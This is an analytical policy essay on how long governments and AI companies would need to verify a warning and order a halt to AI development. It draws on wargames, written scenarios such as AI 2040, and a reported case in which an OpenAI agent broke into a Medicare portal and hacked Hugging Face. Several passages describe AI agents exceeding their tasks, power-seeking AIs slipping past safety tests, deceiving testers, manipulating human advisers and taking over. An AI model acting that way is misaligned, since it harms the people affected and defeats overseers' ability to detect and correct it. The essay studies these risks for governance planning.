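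OpenAI found the Medicare breach only after a separate incident in July, when one of its agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was slow to notice that attack too, according to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. OpenAI then reviewed billions of past training and evaluation runs, and its security team had documented the breach by 12 August.

On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff saw the email the following afternoon, a Friday. On Monday they began checking whether the flaw was real, and they confirmed it on Tuesday 15 September. The Prime Minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email.

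| Interval | Dates in Australia | Length |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August | 54 days at most |
| From the internal record to the email | 12 August to 10 September | 29 days at least |
| From the email to Services Australia's confirmation of the flaw | 10 to 15 September | 5 days |
| From confirmation to the Prime Minister's office | 15 to 19 September | 4 days |

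The whole process took 92 days, and OpenAI held the evidence for the first 83. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a digest of press reports, gives 84 days instead of 83 because it counts from 18 June.

Most of the first 54 days went by before OpenAI noticed the breach. Those days count toward the decision time if it is measured from the breach itself, on 19 June, but not if it is measured from OpenAI's discovery, around 12 August.

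The next 29 days are more relevant to verification. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI had wanted to finish its investigation before giving the Australian agencies a detailed account, and later said that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The government therefore could not begin its checks until OpenAI had finished its own. If OpenAI had sent the email on 12 August and Services Australia had worked at the same pace, it would have confirmed the flaw by about 17 August, four weeks earlier than it did. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Pearlman (2026) reported in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had introduced new measures to prevent a repeat.

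The European officials' worry about relying on developers therefore looks justified, at least in this case. But the breach is a poor guide to how long verification would take in an emergency, because nobody was waiting to decide whether to halt a model. There was also less reason to hurry, since OpenAI had found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or kept its access to the portal. If a company thought one of its models was escaping its control, it would presumably call a minister rather than write to a public inbox.

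In another respect, the Medicare warning was unusually easy to check. Services Australia could look for the flaw in its own portal, and it confirmed the problem the day after it began testing. A government would find it much harder to check a report that a model had deceived its developers, because officials would need access to the model and people who knew how to test it.

The case also shows that verification can be slow even when nobody disputes who was responsible. OpenAI's email said that one of its models had found the flaw, so Australian officials, unlike the players in Robot Insurgency, did not have to choose between opposite responses. The lack of an agreed threshold for reporting may have contributed to the delay. OpenAI called the breach "a new kind of cyber incident" and offered to help Australia develop ways for companies and governments to identify and disclose such events.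 A rule requiring companies to report a breach within, say, three days of discovery could have removed most of the 29-day wait, but it would not have shortened the 54 days before that, when OpenAI had not yet noticed what its agent had done.

The US government's order against Fable 5 came only about a day after Amazon's warning. Because the evidence came from another company, officials didn't have to wait for Anthropic to investigate itself. This is consistent with the idea that evidence reaches officials faster when the developer doesn't control it, but officials also saved time by postponing the joint review until after the order.

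## What do the games show about consulting and bargaining with rivals?

In most of these exercises, players decided they needed a rival government's help and then saw no quick way to get it. The exercises do not show how long real talks would take, because usually nobody plays the rival or the session ends before talks could begin. They are more useful for understanding when an agreement is possible, which seems to depend mainly on what each side expects to happen without one. If one government doesn't believe in the danger, extra negotiating time may achieve nothing.

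### Asking for help in the middle of a crisis

After learning that rogue AI agents were behind the attack, all four groups of players in Robot Insurgency considered cooperation with other countries, including China, vital. Smith and colleagues report that players also expected trouble setting up diplomatic channels as fast as the scenario required. They wanted the United States to build a discreet back channel to Chinese officials before any such crisis, so that both sides would already be familiar with the threat.

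A back channel would shorten only part of the process. Suppose, with invented figures, that American officials need 10 days to reach the right people in Beijing and convince them that the warning is genuine, and another 20 days to agree on what both countries will shut down. An existing channel could remove most of the first 10 days. To shorten the other 20, the two governments would have to discuss in advance what each would do.

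Even an existing channel might fail. In one run, players pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so officials would need a separate, secure way to talk. Players also wanted ways to deter China and other states from taking advantage of a distracted United States. Sending warships toward Taiwan might deter China but could also make Chinese officials less willing to help with the agents.

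Nobody played China in these runs, so the American players never found out whether it would cooperate. A Chinese team might have agreed at once, asked for concessions over Taiwan, or suspected that the agents were an American weapon.

The officials in the European exercises also wanted cooperation, since the dangerous models crossed borders, but Shamir and colleagues found that negotiations were too slow during the crisis. Participants asked for international arrangements that governments could activate quickly. This finding is better evidence of what senior officials expect from diplomacy than of how long diplomacy takes, because the designers set the pace of the crisis and everyone in the room belonged to the same Cabinet, with no foreign government to negotiate with.

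Those officials also debated whether to share intelligence about the threat only with small groups of trusted allies or more widely, even with potential adversaries. A small group can probably agree faster and might be enough to deal with criminals. But a group of allies would leave out China, whose choice would matter a great deal to an American president considering a halt. Officials might then need a second round of talks.

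A government may also spend time deciding whether it wants an agreement with its rival. In Two Moonshots, players who had heard the same briefing disagreed over whether to outpace China or seek an understanding with it. Predd and colleagues traced the split to whether a player worried more about falling behind or about threats to humanity. The two policies conflict because some options for getting ahead could destabilise relations between the two countries. If a President tried to outpace China for a month before seeking an understanding, talks would start a month late and relations would probably be worse.

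Intelligence Rising does have people play the rival governments and companies. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that agreements to slow down were hard to reach and that deception was common. This is better evidence than the opinions of players who only imagined a Chinese reaction, but the rules probably contributed to the result. Because moves are secret, a team that keeps its promise to slow down learns only afterwards whether the others kept theirs. Players who lie also face no consequences after the game, whereas governments have to deal with each other for decades. But a real government might gain far more from cheating than a player does.

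### When a worried government proposes a pause

Two sessions of the AI Futures Project's wargame come closer to a test. In both, people played the American and Chinese governments, and one of the governments wanted a pause (a halt meant to be temporary). One person played in both sessions and compared them afterwards.

In the first game, the American administration was much more worried about AI, and more competent, than the player would expect of a real one. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible. China made a counterproposal but could not win over even economic partners such as Brazil, which were afraid to oppose the United States. The pause went ahead, and the humans won easily.

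In the second session, "Optimal China", the Chinese government was this time the worried and competent one, and it regarded both human extinction and American dominance in AI as unacceptable. Everyone else, including the players for the US government and the companies, behaved as they thought their real counterparts would. China failed to get a pause, and the AIs won easily.

The difference makes sense given what each side could expect without a deal. The United States had more computing power and more influence over other countries, so it could expect to beat China in the race as long as the AIs stayed under control. Almost any pause that gave China a share of the benefits was therefore attractive to China. For the United States, the same pause meant giving up a likely victory, which was worth doing only if Americans feared the AIs.

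As an invented example, suppose the benefits of advanced AI are worth 100 points. If the race continues and humans stay in control, the United States gets 90 and China gets 10. If the AIs take over, both get nothing. The proposed deal prevents a takeover and gives the United States 60 and China 40. Without a deal, each side's expected score is its points from the race multiplied by the probability it assigns to humans staying in control.

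| Who is worried (invented figures) | US expects without a deal | US gets with the deal | China expects without a deal | China gets with the deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US puts the risk of takeover at 50%, China at 10% | 45 | 60 | 9 | 40 |
| US puts the risk of takeover at 10%, China at 50% | 81 | 60 | 5 | 40 |

In the first row, both sides gain from the deal. In the second, China would gain even more, but the United States would lose 21 points by signing. China's fear of AI makes it want a deal more, but gives the United States no new reason to accept.

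China could still have improved its offer by proposing an 85–15 split, which would give the United States 85 points rather than the 81 it would get from racing, and China 15 rather than 5. But the organisers had China consider American dominance as unacceptable as extinction, which ruled out the sort of concession most likely to succeed.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who heads the AI Futures Project, thinks China could have played more boldly. He accepts that its position was difficult, but would like to try again with a China that pushes much harder for a deal at the start. The story began about nine months before superintelligence (AI that is better than the best humans at everything). Turns usually cover one to three months, so China would have had between three and nine of them. With each turn China waits, the United States gets closer to winning the race and China has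 less to bargain with.

Boldness could also mean making the race less attractive to the Americans. In the second game, conventional missile strikes on data centres destroyed much of the world's computing power. Credible threats of such strikes might lower the value of racing from 81 points to below 60, but they could also start a war. The strikes in the game also made Taiwan more contested, because each month of its chip production was now larger relative to the world's remaining computing power.

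Better evidence might have changed American minds more safely. The AI in this game sought power but kept to some ethical limits, so the American companies' safety tests, which mostly looked for flagrant misbehaviour, missed the problem. China therefore had no failed test to show Washington. The AIs also exploited conflicts between the humans, and the player came away thinking that once AI passes a certain level, everyone with real influence will be taking advice from it. Leaders who negotiate late may therefore be relying on AI advisers that would prefer the talks to fail.

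The assigned attitudes probably determined most of the result, since making the US government want a pause removed the biggest obstacle before play began. But each version was run only once, and the AI's randomly drawn goals vary from run to run. The comparison also can't show that nine months is too short for a deal, because an American government that sees no danger might refuse however long it had. To learn how long persuasion takes, the organisers would have to start with an undecided administration and record when in the game's timeline it changed its mind.

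### A deal worked out on paper

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a written scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI down. Nobody played it as a game, so its writers chose China's responses. The AI Futures Project describes the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction, but plausible enough to aim for. Scott Alexander, who helped write it, says in his Astral Codex Ten post *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the American government in the scenario makes only good decisions, while other countries act in their own interests and try to thwart it when doing so benefits them.

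Kokotajlo told Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that AI dominates the 2028 presidential election in the scenario, and that the winner then carries out the AI policy he or she campaigned on. Without a deal, superintelligence would arrive in 2030. If talks begin when the new president takes office in January 2029, the two governments have less than two years to negotiate and begin a pause.

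That is too little time to invent ways to check that the other side has really stopped. This problem is separate from verifying the original warning and arises only once governments are discussing a deal. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* describes how the AI Futures Project ran into it while writing a scenario. The team wanted the two countries to agree before either had built an AI that could program better than any human, but a robust agreement would be much more difficult without verification technology, much of which did not exist. So they went back and had the technology developed earlier in the story, through a crash programme named after Operation Warp Speed, the American effort to speed up Covid vaccines.

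Alexander estimates that the monitoring equipment would take one to two years to get ready. If work began only in January 2029, the equipment would be ready between January 2030 and January 2031, when superintelligence might already exist. If work began two years earlier, the equipment would be ready when the talks opened, and developing it would not delay the decision.

The equipment would go into licensed data centres, and each country could inspect the other's. The paper estimates that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing AI chips, mostly because large data centres are hard to hide. It also estimates that a secret project running on the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to give its owner a decisive advantage. If that is right, a government could agree to stop without being certain that its rival had declared every chip.

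The order of events also saves time, because negotiators don't have to settle the hardest issues before anyone stops. In *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a*, each country first declares its computing power, then the whole world pauses new training runs, and a long negotiation over the rules for resuming follows. The pause would probably rely on a fairly simple check that data centres are only answering users' questions and not training new models. The US government's order against Fable 5 followed a similar sequence on a smaller scale.

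Kokotajlo imagines hundreds of officials on each side calling each other routinely, rather than a single treaty conference. In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he compares this to American and Soviet coordination during the Second World War, when staffs who did not trust each other were in constant contact about who would do what. The officials might agree on a first, limited halt within days, though the wartime allies had the advantage of a common enemy that nobody doubted was dangerous.

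Friedman criticized *AI 2040* in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, arguing that a scenario meant to stress-test a policy cannot simply assume the political transformation that the policy depends on. He notes that individual authors gave the plan a 3% to 15% chance of happening, and that in their own analysis they estimated about a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years.

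*AI 2040* answers partly that China has good reasons to agree, since it shares the fear of losing control and is behind in the race, so an enforced tie would suit it. Kokotajlo has also become slightly more hopeful, raising his estimate for Plan A from 15% to 18% after the Hugging Face hack in July. Before *AI 2040* appeared, one reader had complained that such scenarios assume somebody has the authority to pause AI, and another that governments don't always act rationally. The AI Futures Project replied to the second that a plan is weaker if it works only when a major actor goes against its incentives, but can still be viable if there is a good argument that the actor will do so.

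These replies are more convincing about China than about the United States. The scenario gives reasons for China to agree but assumes that the United States is willing, and the Optimal China game suggests that American willingness is harder to get. Kokotajlo partly concedes the point. He told Lawfare that he might regret having almost nothing important happen in the scenario before the deal with China, and that the United States would be more likely to get a deal if it had already adopted a version of the rules at home. He also hopes that people will start testing such plans in wargames, with someone whose job is to make them fail. He cites one of the Japanese navy's wargames before the Battle of Midway in 1942, in which the player commanding the American fleet ambushed the Japanese from the north and wrecked their fleet. The planners dismissed the result because they assumed the Americans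 did not know the attack was coming.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* makes a different criticism, arguing that the agreement, once in force, is only a transparency mechanism. It lets each country see what the other is training, but whether a dangerous practice gets banned still depends on which governments have the most bargaining power. At one point in the scenario, the leaders bargain, threaten and yell before Xi Jinping agrees to a ban on condition that the United States adopts it too. If the critic is right, the deal would help governments discover dangers sooner, but they would still have to bargain over each new halt.

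### How long can a company with a one-month lead deliberate?

Rival companies create the same problem on a shorter timescale. Suppose a frontier developer is 30 days ahead of its nearest competitor when its staff find a warning sign and its leaders suspend training. If verifying the sign takes 10 days, the company has 20 days left to find the cause, fix it and restart before the competitor catches up. If the fix takes 25 days, the company ends up five days behind.

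The company can protect its lead by letting training continue during the discussion, but it would then be running a system that it suspects is dangerous. Suspending training is safer, but it gives the company's leaders a strong commercial reason to finish the discussion within a month, whether or not they understand the problem. Competitors also keep their best models secret, so a company that believes it is 30 days ahead might be only ten days ahead.

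A halt by one company also does little to delay the danger, because the competitor will reach the same level 30 days later, perhaps with the same flaw. The leaders can therefore argue, sincerely or not, that the world is safer if they stay ahead. Publishing the warning might persuade the competitor to stop too, but its staff would have to believe a rival that benefits if they stop.

The problem is worse when the AI to be shut down is also doing the research. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* gives the example of Agent-4, a fictional system that makes its company's research 50 times faster while a Chinese competitor is two months behind. If the company shuts Agent-4 down, it cripples its own research and gives up the lead. Letting human researchers carry on alone would hardly help. If AI makes research ten times faster at both companies, a 30-day lead equals 300 days of work at the old pace.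 With its AI switched off, the leader makes one day's worth of progress each day while its competitor makes ten, so the lead shrinks by nine days' worth of work each day. It disappears after about 33 days, only three days later than if the leader had stopped all research.

A government can loosen this limit by stopping all its companies at once. None of them would then fall behind the others, so only the country's lead over foreign competitors would matter. In August 2026 Kokotajlo put the American lead over China at about six months, which he thought would allow a slowdown of a few months without a deal. The limit may be looser still if he is right that Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, since slowing American companies would then slow Chinese ones too. A government could also try to extend its lead by pressure or force, such as stricter export controls or sabotage of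 China's AI programme.

The one-month limit comes from arithmetic, and players have not demonstrated it. Companies do seem to see the appeal of stopping together. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that 1,000 AI company employees had signed a petition saying the government should be able to slow AI development and coordinate this with other governments, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less endorsed it.

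### Where real talks stand

American and Chinese leaders have discussed AI but have not agreed to slow its development. In 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. When Donald Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, they said they would work together on AI. A later summit in Beijing produced a system for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents, which the podcast *AI, Honestly* called real but thin.

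An incident-notification system resembles the back channel that players in Robot Insurgency wanted. It could save some of the days officials would otherwise spend finding someone to call, but it would save less time on the bargaining that follows, because notifying a rival of a danger does not commit either side to stop.

The UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a forum of large economies, to seek a broader agreement on AI called the "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The United States and China both belong to the G20, so the proposal would at least bring the two main rivals into the same discussion. But the G20 also includes 17 other countries, the European Union and the African Union, and agreeing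 on a text with all of them could take longer than a deal between Washington and Beijing. Disclosure and independent checks might make a future warning quicker to verify, but the governments or companies concerned would still have to decide separately on a halt.

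## What do the games show about domestic politics and orders to companies?

A government that believes the warning and has stopped waiting for its rivals still has to give an order to a domestic company. Players who were already inclined to act hesitated here for two main reasons. Some would have had to act against a company their own government had promoted, and others doubted that anyone could carry out the order. The games show less about legislatures and elections, because in most of them no player has to win a vote.

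### Turning on a company the state has backed

The Cabinets in the European exercises had helped create their own problem, since the state had publicly backed and funded the developer of FlowGPT, the model that criminals were using. Shamir and colleagues found that acting against the company would have forced the government to admit that its oversight had failed, and to accept the political and economic damage from harming a business it had treated as strategically important. For example, a minister who had announced the funding a year earlier would have to explain to parliament why the government now wanted the company's main product withdrawn.

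Ministers in that position have a reason to ask for one more test or to try a milder measure first. An order would hurt them politically right away, and if it worked, few voters would thank them because the attacks would never happen.

In this scenario, the open-weight rival took away the government's leverage in the second turn, so a Cabinet that had spent the first turn protecting its investment would have missed its best chance to act. The sessions help explain why ministers might put off an order, but they don't show how long ministers would have before it became useless, because the rival arrived on a scripted date.

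Public funding might also speed up a halt. A government that can threaten to withhold the next payment may get a company to withdraw a model within days, without using any legal power. RAND Europe could test which effect is stronger by rerunning the scenario with a developer that the government had never funded.

The US government's order against Fable 5 is a rough comparison. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) described an "ongoing feud" between the administration and Anthropic, so this was hardly a company that officials favoured. They decided in about a day, and much of the criticism came afterwards. Within four days of the order, nearly 150 security leaders had signed an open letter asking the administration to reverse it. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who organised the letter, complained of a precedent that "American models can't do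 defensive security research". Some players in Robot Insurgency had the same worry when they argued for continuing AI research during the crisis. Bad relations with Anthropic may have made the order politically easier, but officials also had export-control powers ready to use, and one case isn't enough to tell which explains the quick decision.

A government can also become attached to a model by using it. In *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025), the fictional company OpenBrain shows its new model Agent-2 to American officials in February 2027. The Defense Department thinks the model offers a critical advantage in cyberwarfare. A staffer gives the President a memo with options ranging from business as usual to nationalising the company. The President's advisers from the tech industry argue that nationalisation would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs", and he settles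 for extra security requirements in the company's defence contract. These come too late to stop Chinese spies from stealing the model.

This is fiction, and the writers chose the date of the theft, just as RAND Europe's designers chose when the open-weight model arrived. But the President's reasoning is believable. He has no past funding decision to defend, and he holds back because the dangerous model is also useful to him.

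### Skipping the normal process

In Two Moonshots, the players who pushed to bypass normal government procedure expected the first country with AGI to gain a lasting advantage. Girven lists the ability to act quickly among the needs that recurred across the six runs.

The players who wanted to skip procedure were mostly in a hurry to help American AI companies. Predd and colleagues report that players saw a case for giving the companies access to sensitive or classified data. Players who worried more about safety leaned toward an understanding with China, which takes time to negotiate. Those most willing to skip procedure were therefore probably not the most willing to stop AI development, so their impatience is poor evidence that a government would halt it quickly.

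Skipping procedure can also postpone a delay instead of removing it. Suppose a proper legal review of a halt takes ten days and produces an order that survives in court. A President who skips the review signs an order on day 1, but a judge suspends it on day 8, and government lawyers need until day 25 to write a better one. The company trains its model for 18 days, one before the first order and 17 while that order is suspended, compared with ten days if the President had waited for the review.

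The hasty order would be the better choice if it held up in court, or if the company did not challenge it. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 within hours, although Bullock at LawAI thought the order's legal basis was very weak. But a company that expects to lose its lead permanently has more reason to go to court. Players in Two Moonshots didn't have to consider a legal challenge, because the game has no judges and ends with advice to the President.

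### Which machines, and who can switch them off?

The players in Robot Insurgency had more doubts about whether the government could shut down so many machines than about whether to act. They also wanted to cut off critical infrastructure before the rogue agents reached it.

One obstacle was a lack of information. Smith and colleagues report that players asked for ways to shut down the riskiest systems and leave the rest running. To do that, officials would need to know which robots, drones and automated controls were in use across the country, and who owned them. They would also need help at short notice from the companies that make and operate these systems, some of them foreign, since the United States imports many of its robots.

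Players discussed building shutdown switches into such machines. Some thought the switches would have to be physical, because rogue agents might have compromised the software. In two runs, players also raised concerns about security and civil rights. Hackers could presumably try to use any switch that officials can use remotely, and a government could misuse it against its own citizens.

These doubts could slow a decision because officials may put off an order they do not expect to work. A President who hears that a shutdown might take months, and might leave the most dangerous machines running, may well ask his advisers for a better option.

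A halt to frontier AI development would be easier to carry out in this respect, because officials would be dealing with a handful of developers and their large data centres rather than every delivery robot in the country. But the order against Fable 5 met a similar problem to the players', because Anthropic had no reliable way to shut out only foreign nationals. An order to stop only the dangerous part of a company's research could fail in the same way if the company cannot separate that part from the rest.

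Players also could not estimate the economic side effects of their emergency measures. In the second turn, all four groups wanted to attack the agents, with ideas ranging from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. They also wanted backups for finance, food and health care, and plans to spare residents the worst effects of a shutdown. Better economic estimates would help officials choose between such measures, but someone would have to prepare the estimates before the crisis.

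### Would the public slow a halt down?

Only two of the four groups in Robot Insurgency chose to discuss the public's reaction. In the first turn, they wanted to prevent a panic that might interfere with their preferred response. By the second turn, they were also considering how people might defend themselves against the AI. Some players thought civilians could help, perhaps even by destroying dangerous machines. Others objected that vigilantes might destroy equipment the country would need for its recovery. Neither group reached a consensus, though both agreed the government would need effective messaging.

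The European officials found specific, practical information for the people most exposed more useful than broad warnings or silence. A Cabinet could prepare these messages while investigators were still working, so they need not delay the decision.

The public might also push a government to act sooner. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Wargaming Response in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster*, cites a Wall Street Journal poll from late September 2026 in which 63% of American adults supported an immediate pause in AI development. A President who ordered a halt after a disaster might therefore gain support, though voters might change their minds if the halt caused a recession and people lost jobs or pensions. Two-hour exercises end before players reach that stage.

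### Two policy actions in two years

Intelligence Rising builds elections into its rules. An earlier version of the paper on its 43 games (Gruetzemacher, 2024) reports that government policy in the games was slow and reactive, and that American elections disrupted it. The rules probably caused much of this.

A US election comes every two turns, which represent four years, so a government limited to two policy actions a turn can average at most one a year. In 2026, the real US government issued an executive order on reviewing frontier models in early June, restricted Fable 5 on 12 June, lifted the restrictions on 30 June and announced another executive order on 29 September. If each counts as one action, the American team would need two turns, or four years, to do what the administration did in under four months.

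The comparison is a little unfair, because one action in the game can be much broader than a letter to one company and might stand for a whole national programme. The limit also looks more reasonable for laws than for executive orders. According to Curi, company executives in October 2026 thought AI regulation had no chance of passing then, so a limit of one major law a year may even be higher than is realistic.

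The rules also help make policy reactive. Teams commit their moves in secret, so a government can't respond to a company's dangerous breakthrough until the next turn, two years later in the story. If the government uses both its actions on the latest crisis, it has none left to prevent another.

Players still choose how to use their two actions, and a team could spend its first turn setting up an inspection agency before anything goes wrong. If teams rarely do so, that is some evidence of how people behave. But the designers also meant companies to get ahead of passive governments, and a government that tries to nationalise a company faces extra checks. To test whether teams act late because of the players or the rules, the organisers could give some groups four actions a turn. If those groups still waited for a crisis, that would point to the players.

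The facilitators' finding about elections has the same weakness. The rules fix the date of each election and dice decide the winner, so elections disrupt the game on schedule even if the voters in the story have no reason to change their government. A real presidential election is much less likely to interrupt a decision that lasts weeks. About 75 days pass between an American presidential election and the inauguration, so a 60-day decision would overlap with that period if it began in the 60 days before the election or the 75 days after it. Those 135 days are about 9% of the 1,461 days in a four-year term, so the chance of an overlap is about 9% if a warning is equally likely on any day.

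An overlap could still be serious, since an outgoing President might leave the decision to a successor who had not yet seen the evidence. An election can also speed up the decision, as in *AI 2040*, where the new President takes office with an AI policy ready to carry out.

Gruetzemacher reports that no team delayed deploying an AI system over safety concerns. The limit on policy actions doesn't explain this result as easily, because teams could have chosen to delay. But the game presents AI as a race, and players who hold back risk losing to the others. The games therefore offer no examples of how long a team takes to decide on a safety delay.

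### A committee vote in a story

*AI 2027* instead imagines a committee of company leaders and government officials voting on whether to slow down. The story splits at this vote into two endings, "race" and "slowdown". The writers finished the race ending first, then wrote the slowdown ending from roughly the same premises because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome.

Tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people informed the scenario, but the writers wanted both outcomes and wrote a vote for each, so neither vote is a record of what players did. The two endings show that the writers thought the decision was close enough to go either way and expected a great deal to depend on it.

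A joint committee is still worth testing because it could speed up or slow down a decision. Officials who sit with the company's leaders can see the evidence sooner than officials who have to wait for an email. But the company also gets a say in whether to halt its own work. If it holds half the seats and all its members vote to carry on, the officials can at most tie the vote. In the 2026 story about Agent-4, by contrast, the President orders the shutdown himself, and no committee can block him. The AI Futures Project could add such a committee to its wargame, give the players conflicting evidence, and record how many turns they need to reach a majority.

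### What the companies expect

AI companies have been thinking about how politicians would respond to a disaster. The executives in Curi's account expect a disaster that cuts off access to banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many people in the industry told Curi they expected a major event within six to 12 months. Those planning for such a disaster assume that Democrats, whom they expected to be stronger after the November 2026 midterm elections, would move fast to shut down AI.

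They also expect such an attempt to face obstacles. Members of Congress may not understand the technology well enough to legislate quickly. The economy depends so heavily on building AI infrastructure that slowing construction could seriously damage it. Anyone can already download capable open-weight models. Most cybersecurity professionals also think defenders will need AI to fight rogue AI.

Several of these obstacles also came up in the games. Players in Robot Insurgency feared the economic effects of a shutdown and wanted AI for defence, and the European officials lost their leverage because of an open-weight model. This agreement is only weak confirmation, because RAND had already published its findings on Robot Insurgency and the planners may have read them. Companies that would lose money in a shutdown also have an interest in believing that it would not work, and in telling Congress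 so.

Wilkins calls the companies' planning Pentagon-style "war games", but neither article describes opposing teams, turns or a clock. The planning may be closer to a discussion than to a wargame, and it provides no data on delays.

Company executives want to shape the legislation that American leaders would turn to after a catastrophe, which could affect how long a real decision takes. If a bill is ready, Congress can start by debating its text, which may save weeks. But the companies' preferred bill might not include a halt, and legislators who wanted one would then have to start again or choose another text. Some Democrats have proposed banning superintelligence or pausing advanced AI development. A proposal to require a kill switch on advanced AI has support from both parties and some of the industry, although experts doubt that anyone could turn off all AI systems.

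### Agreeing on the actions beforehand

Companies can prepare some decisions without waiting for Congress. In *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) used published research, interviews and five tabletop exercises designed by RAND to look for steps that businesses and civil society could take under existing laws and market conditions. They suggest that frontier developers, cloud providers and companies that use AI for high-risk purposes should have separate teams for AI risk and formal escalation routes, which set out who must hear about a problem and who decides what to do. They also suggest that these companies should write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for its intended use.

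A formal escalation route could save time. Suppose an engineer finds signs that a model in training is deceiving its testers. Without a route, the engineer takes three days to convince a manager, the manager takes four to reach the head of safety, and the company's leaders discuss the matter five days later at their regular meeting. Training continues for all 12 days. With a route agreed in advance, the engineer calls a named risk officer, who can suspend training for three days on his or her own authority while the leaders decide whether to extend the suspension.

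A false alarm would delay the company's training by three days. Its leaders can decide whether that delay is acceptable in a calm month, when nobody yet knows whose project will be interrupted. European officials wanted governments to have agreed thresholds for similar reasons.

A company can also ignore its own procedure when a competitor is close behind. Cibralic and colleagues propose that large customers, investors and insurers reward careful developers by including safety criteria in their purchasing and vetting. An insurer might, for example, refuse to cover a developer whose risk officer has no power to suspend training. This would give the company a financial reason to follow its procedure, though perhaps not a strong enough one if leadership in AI were at stake.

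For smaller companies that use AI, Cibralic and colleagues propose a simpler minimum, including an inventory of where they use it, a named executive in charge and procedures for humans to override the system in important uses. If the owners of robots and automated infrastructure had kept such inventories, the players in Robot Insurgency could have asked for them instead of starting from a general list of critical sectors. Override procedures would also have made some of the shutdowns more practical.

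None of these exercises compared groups that had a plan with groups that did not. Smith and colleagues write that future runs of Robot Insurgency may ask players to criticise ready-made response plans in order to improve them. If RAND gave the plans to only half of the groups and recorded when each group settled on its advice, it could also test whether having a plan helps groups decide sooner or just gives them more to discuss.

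## Can a number of days or months be read off these games?

The games played so far probably don't show how many days or months a decision to halt AI development would take. None of the reports on these AI exercises gives a measured decision time, though a measurement may exist for some of the many runs that have no public report.

Girven writes that each RAND run adds a record of players' discussions, decisions and "moments of hesitation". But the notetakers Smith and colleagues describe listened instead for the issues players struggled with, the capabilities they wanted and the plans they thought somebody should write. The Institute for Security and Technology had its players respond to a possible loss of control "in real time", but its account does not record how long any response took.

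A facilitator could fill that gap in an afternoon with a stopwatch, but what the result means, if anything, depends on how the game represents time.

### What would a stopwatch measure?

The script of Robot Insurgency sets the time between the attack and the naming of the attacker at one week, so that week is not a measurement. A table of the four runs would show an average of seven days with no variation, which would look like an unusually precise result.

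A delay can be attributed to the players only if they could have shortened it by behaving differently. If one group takes 40 minutes to agree to isolate a data centre and another takes ten, both had the same reason to argue, because the script didn't identify the attacker, but the extra 30 minutes came from the players.

Designers can also affect the pace without scripting a delay. *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises* (Averch and Lavin, 1964) compared three ways of structuring a crisis game at RAND and found that the structure sometimes determined how fast the conflict escalated.

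Compressed time creates a different problem. In the AI Futures Project's game, as the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance runs it, 30 minutes of play cover one to three months. Game time therefore passes about 1,440 to 4,320 times faster than real time. Even at the lower ratio, a two-hour Cabinet meeting would have to fit into about five seconds of play.

Players can't talk faster to match the game's clock, so their conversations take up far too much game time. Suppose a real decision needs 20 days of tests followed by three hours of argument. In a game where each half-hour turn represents a month, the facilitator can represent the tests accurately by announcing the results 20 days into the story. But three hours of argument would use up six turns, or six months. The decision would take about 200 days in the game, compared with just over 20 in reality.

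The game clock can also make a decision look too quick. Discussion ends when the turn does, so a dispute that would occupy a real Cabinet for two weeks may end after 25 minutes because the President's player has to announce something. Multiplying or dividing game time by a fixed number can't correct for both this error and the one that makes decisions look too slow.

The time players spend on logistics can distort how long a decision appears to take. *A Global Climate-Change Policy Exercise* (Parson, 1996) describes a three-day trial of a game about climate negotiations, held at a research institute in Austria in July 1995. The 25 participants formed four teams, representing the European Union, Russia, China and the United States. They spent much of their time on the mechanics of negotiation, such as deciding whom to talk to first and moving between meetings. If a half-hour turn represents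 three months, ten minutes spent looking for another team would add 30 days to the simulated timeline.

Parson's players debated the world of 2005 on one day and the world of 2020 on the next. Parson wrote in a companion paper, *How Should We Study Global Environmental Problems?* (1996), that games about slow problems need long steps between decisions, which tend to feel arbitrary. He contrasted these games with the more common ones about crises. The AI Futures Project's game combines the two, because its players face a crisis while game time advances by the month.

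The climate trial also failed to make players feel an emergency. For the second day, the designers invented a panic in Europe over a new Little Ice Age, but the European teams decided that their countries were rich enough to adapt and faced no real crisis. Parson concluded that a crisis game needs serious harm, information that arrives at a rapid and realistic pace, and demands for quick decisions. The European teams had none of these, so timing them would have revealed little about how fast governments move in an emergency.

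RAND's meetings avoid the compression problem because players talk at natural speed, so the time a group took to settle on its advice would show how long such a meeting lasts. But the schedule gives each group two hours for two turns, including briefings by an expert. A group that agrees early will probably keep talking until the facilitator moves on, and a group that needs three hours has to stop after two.

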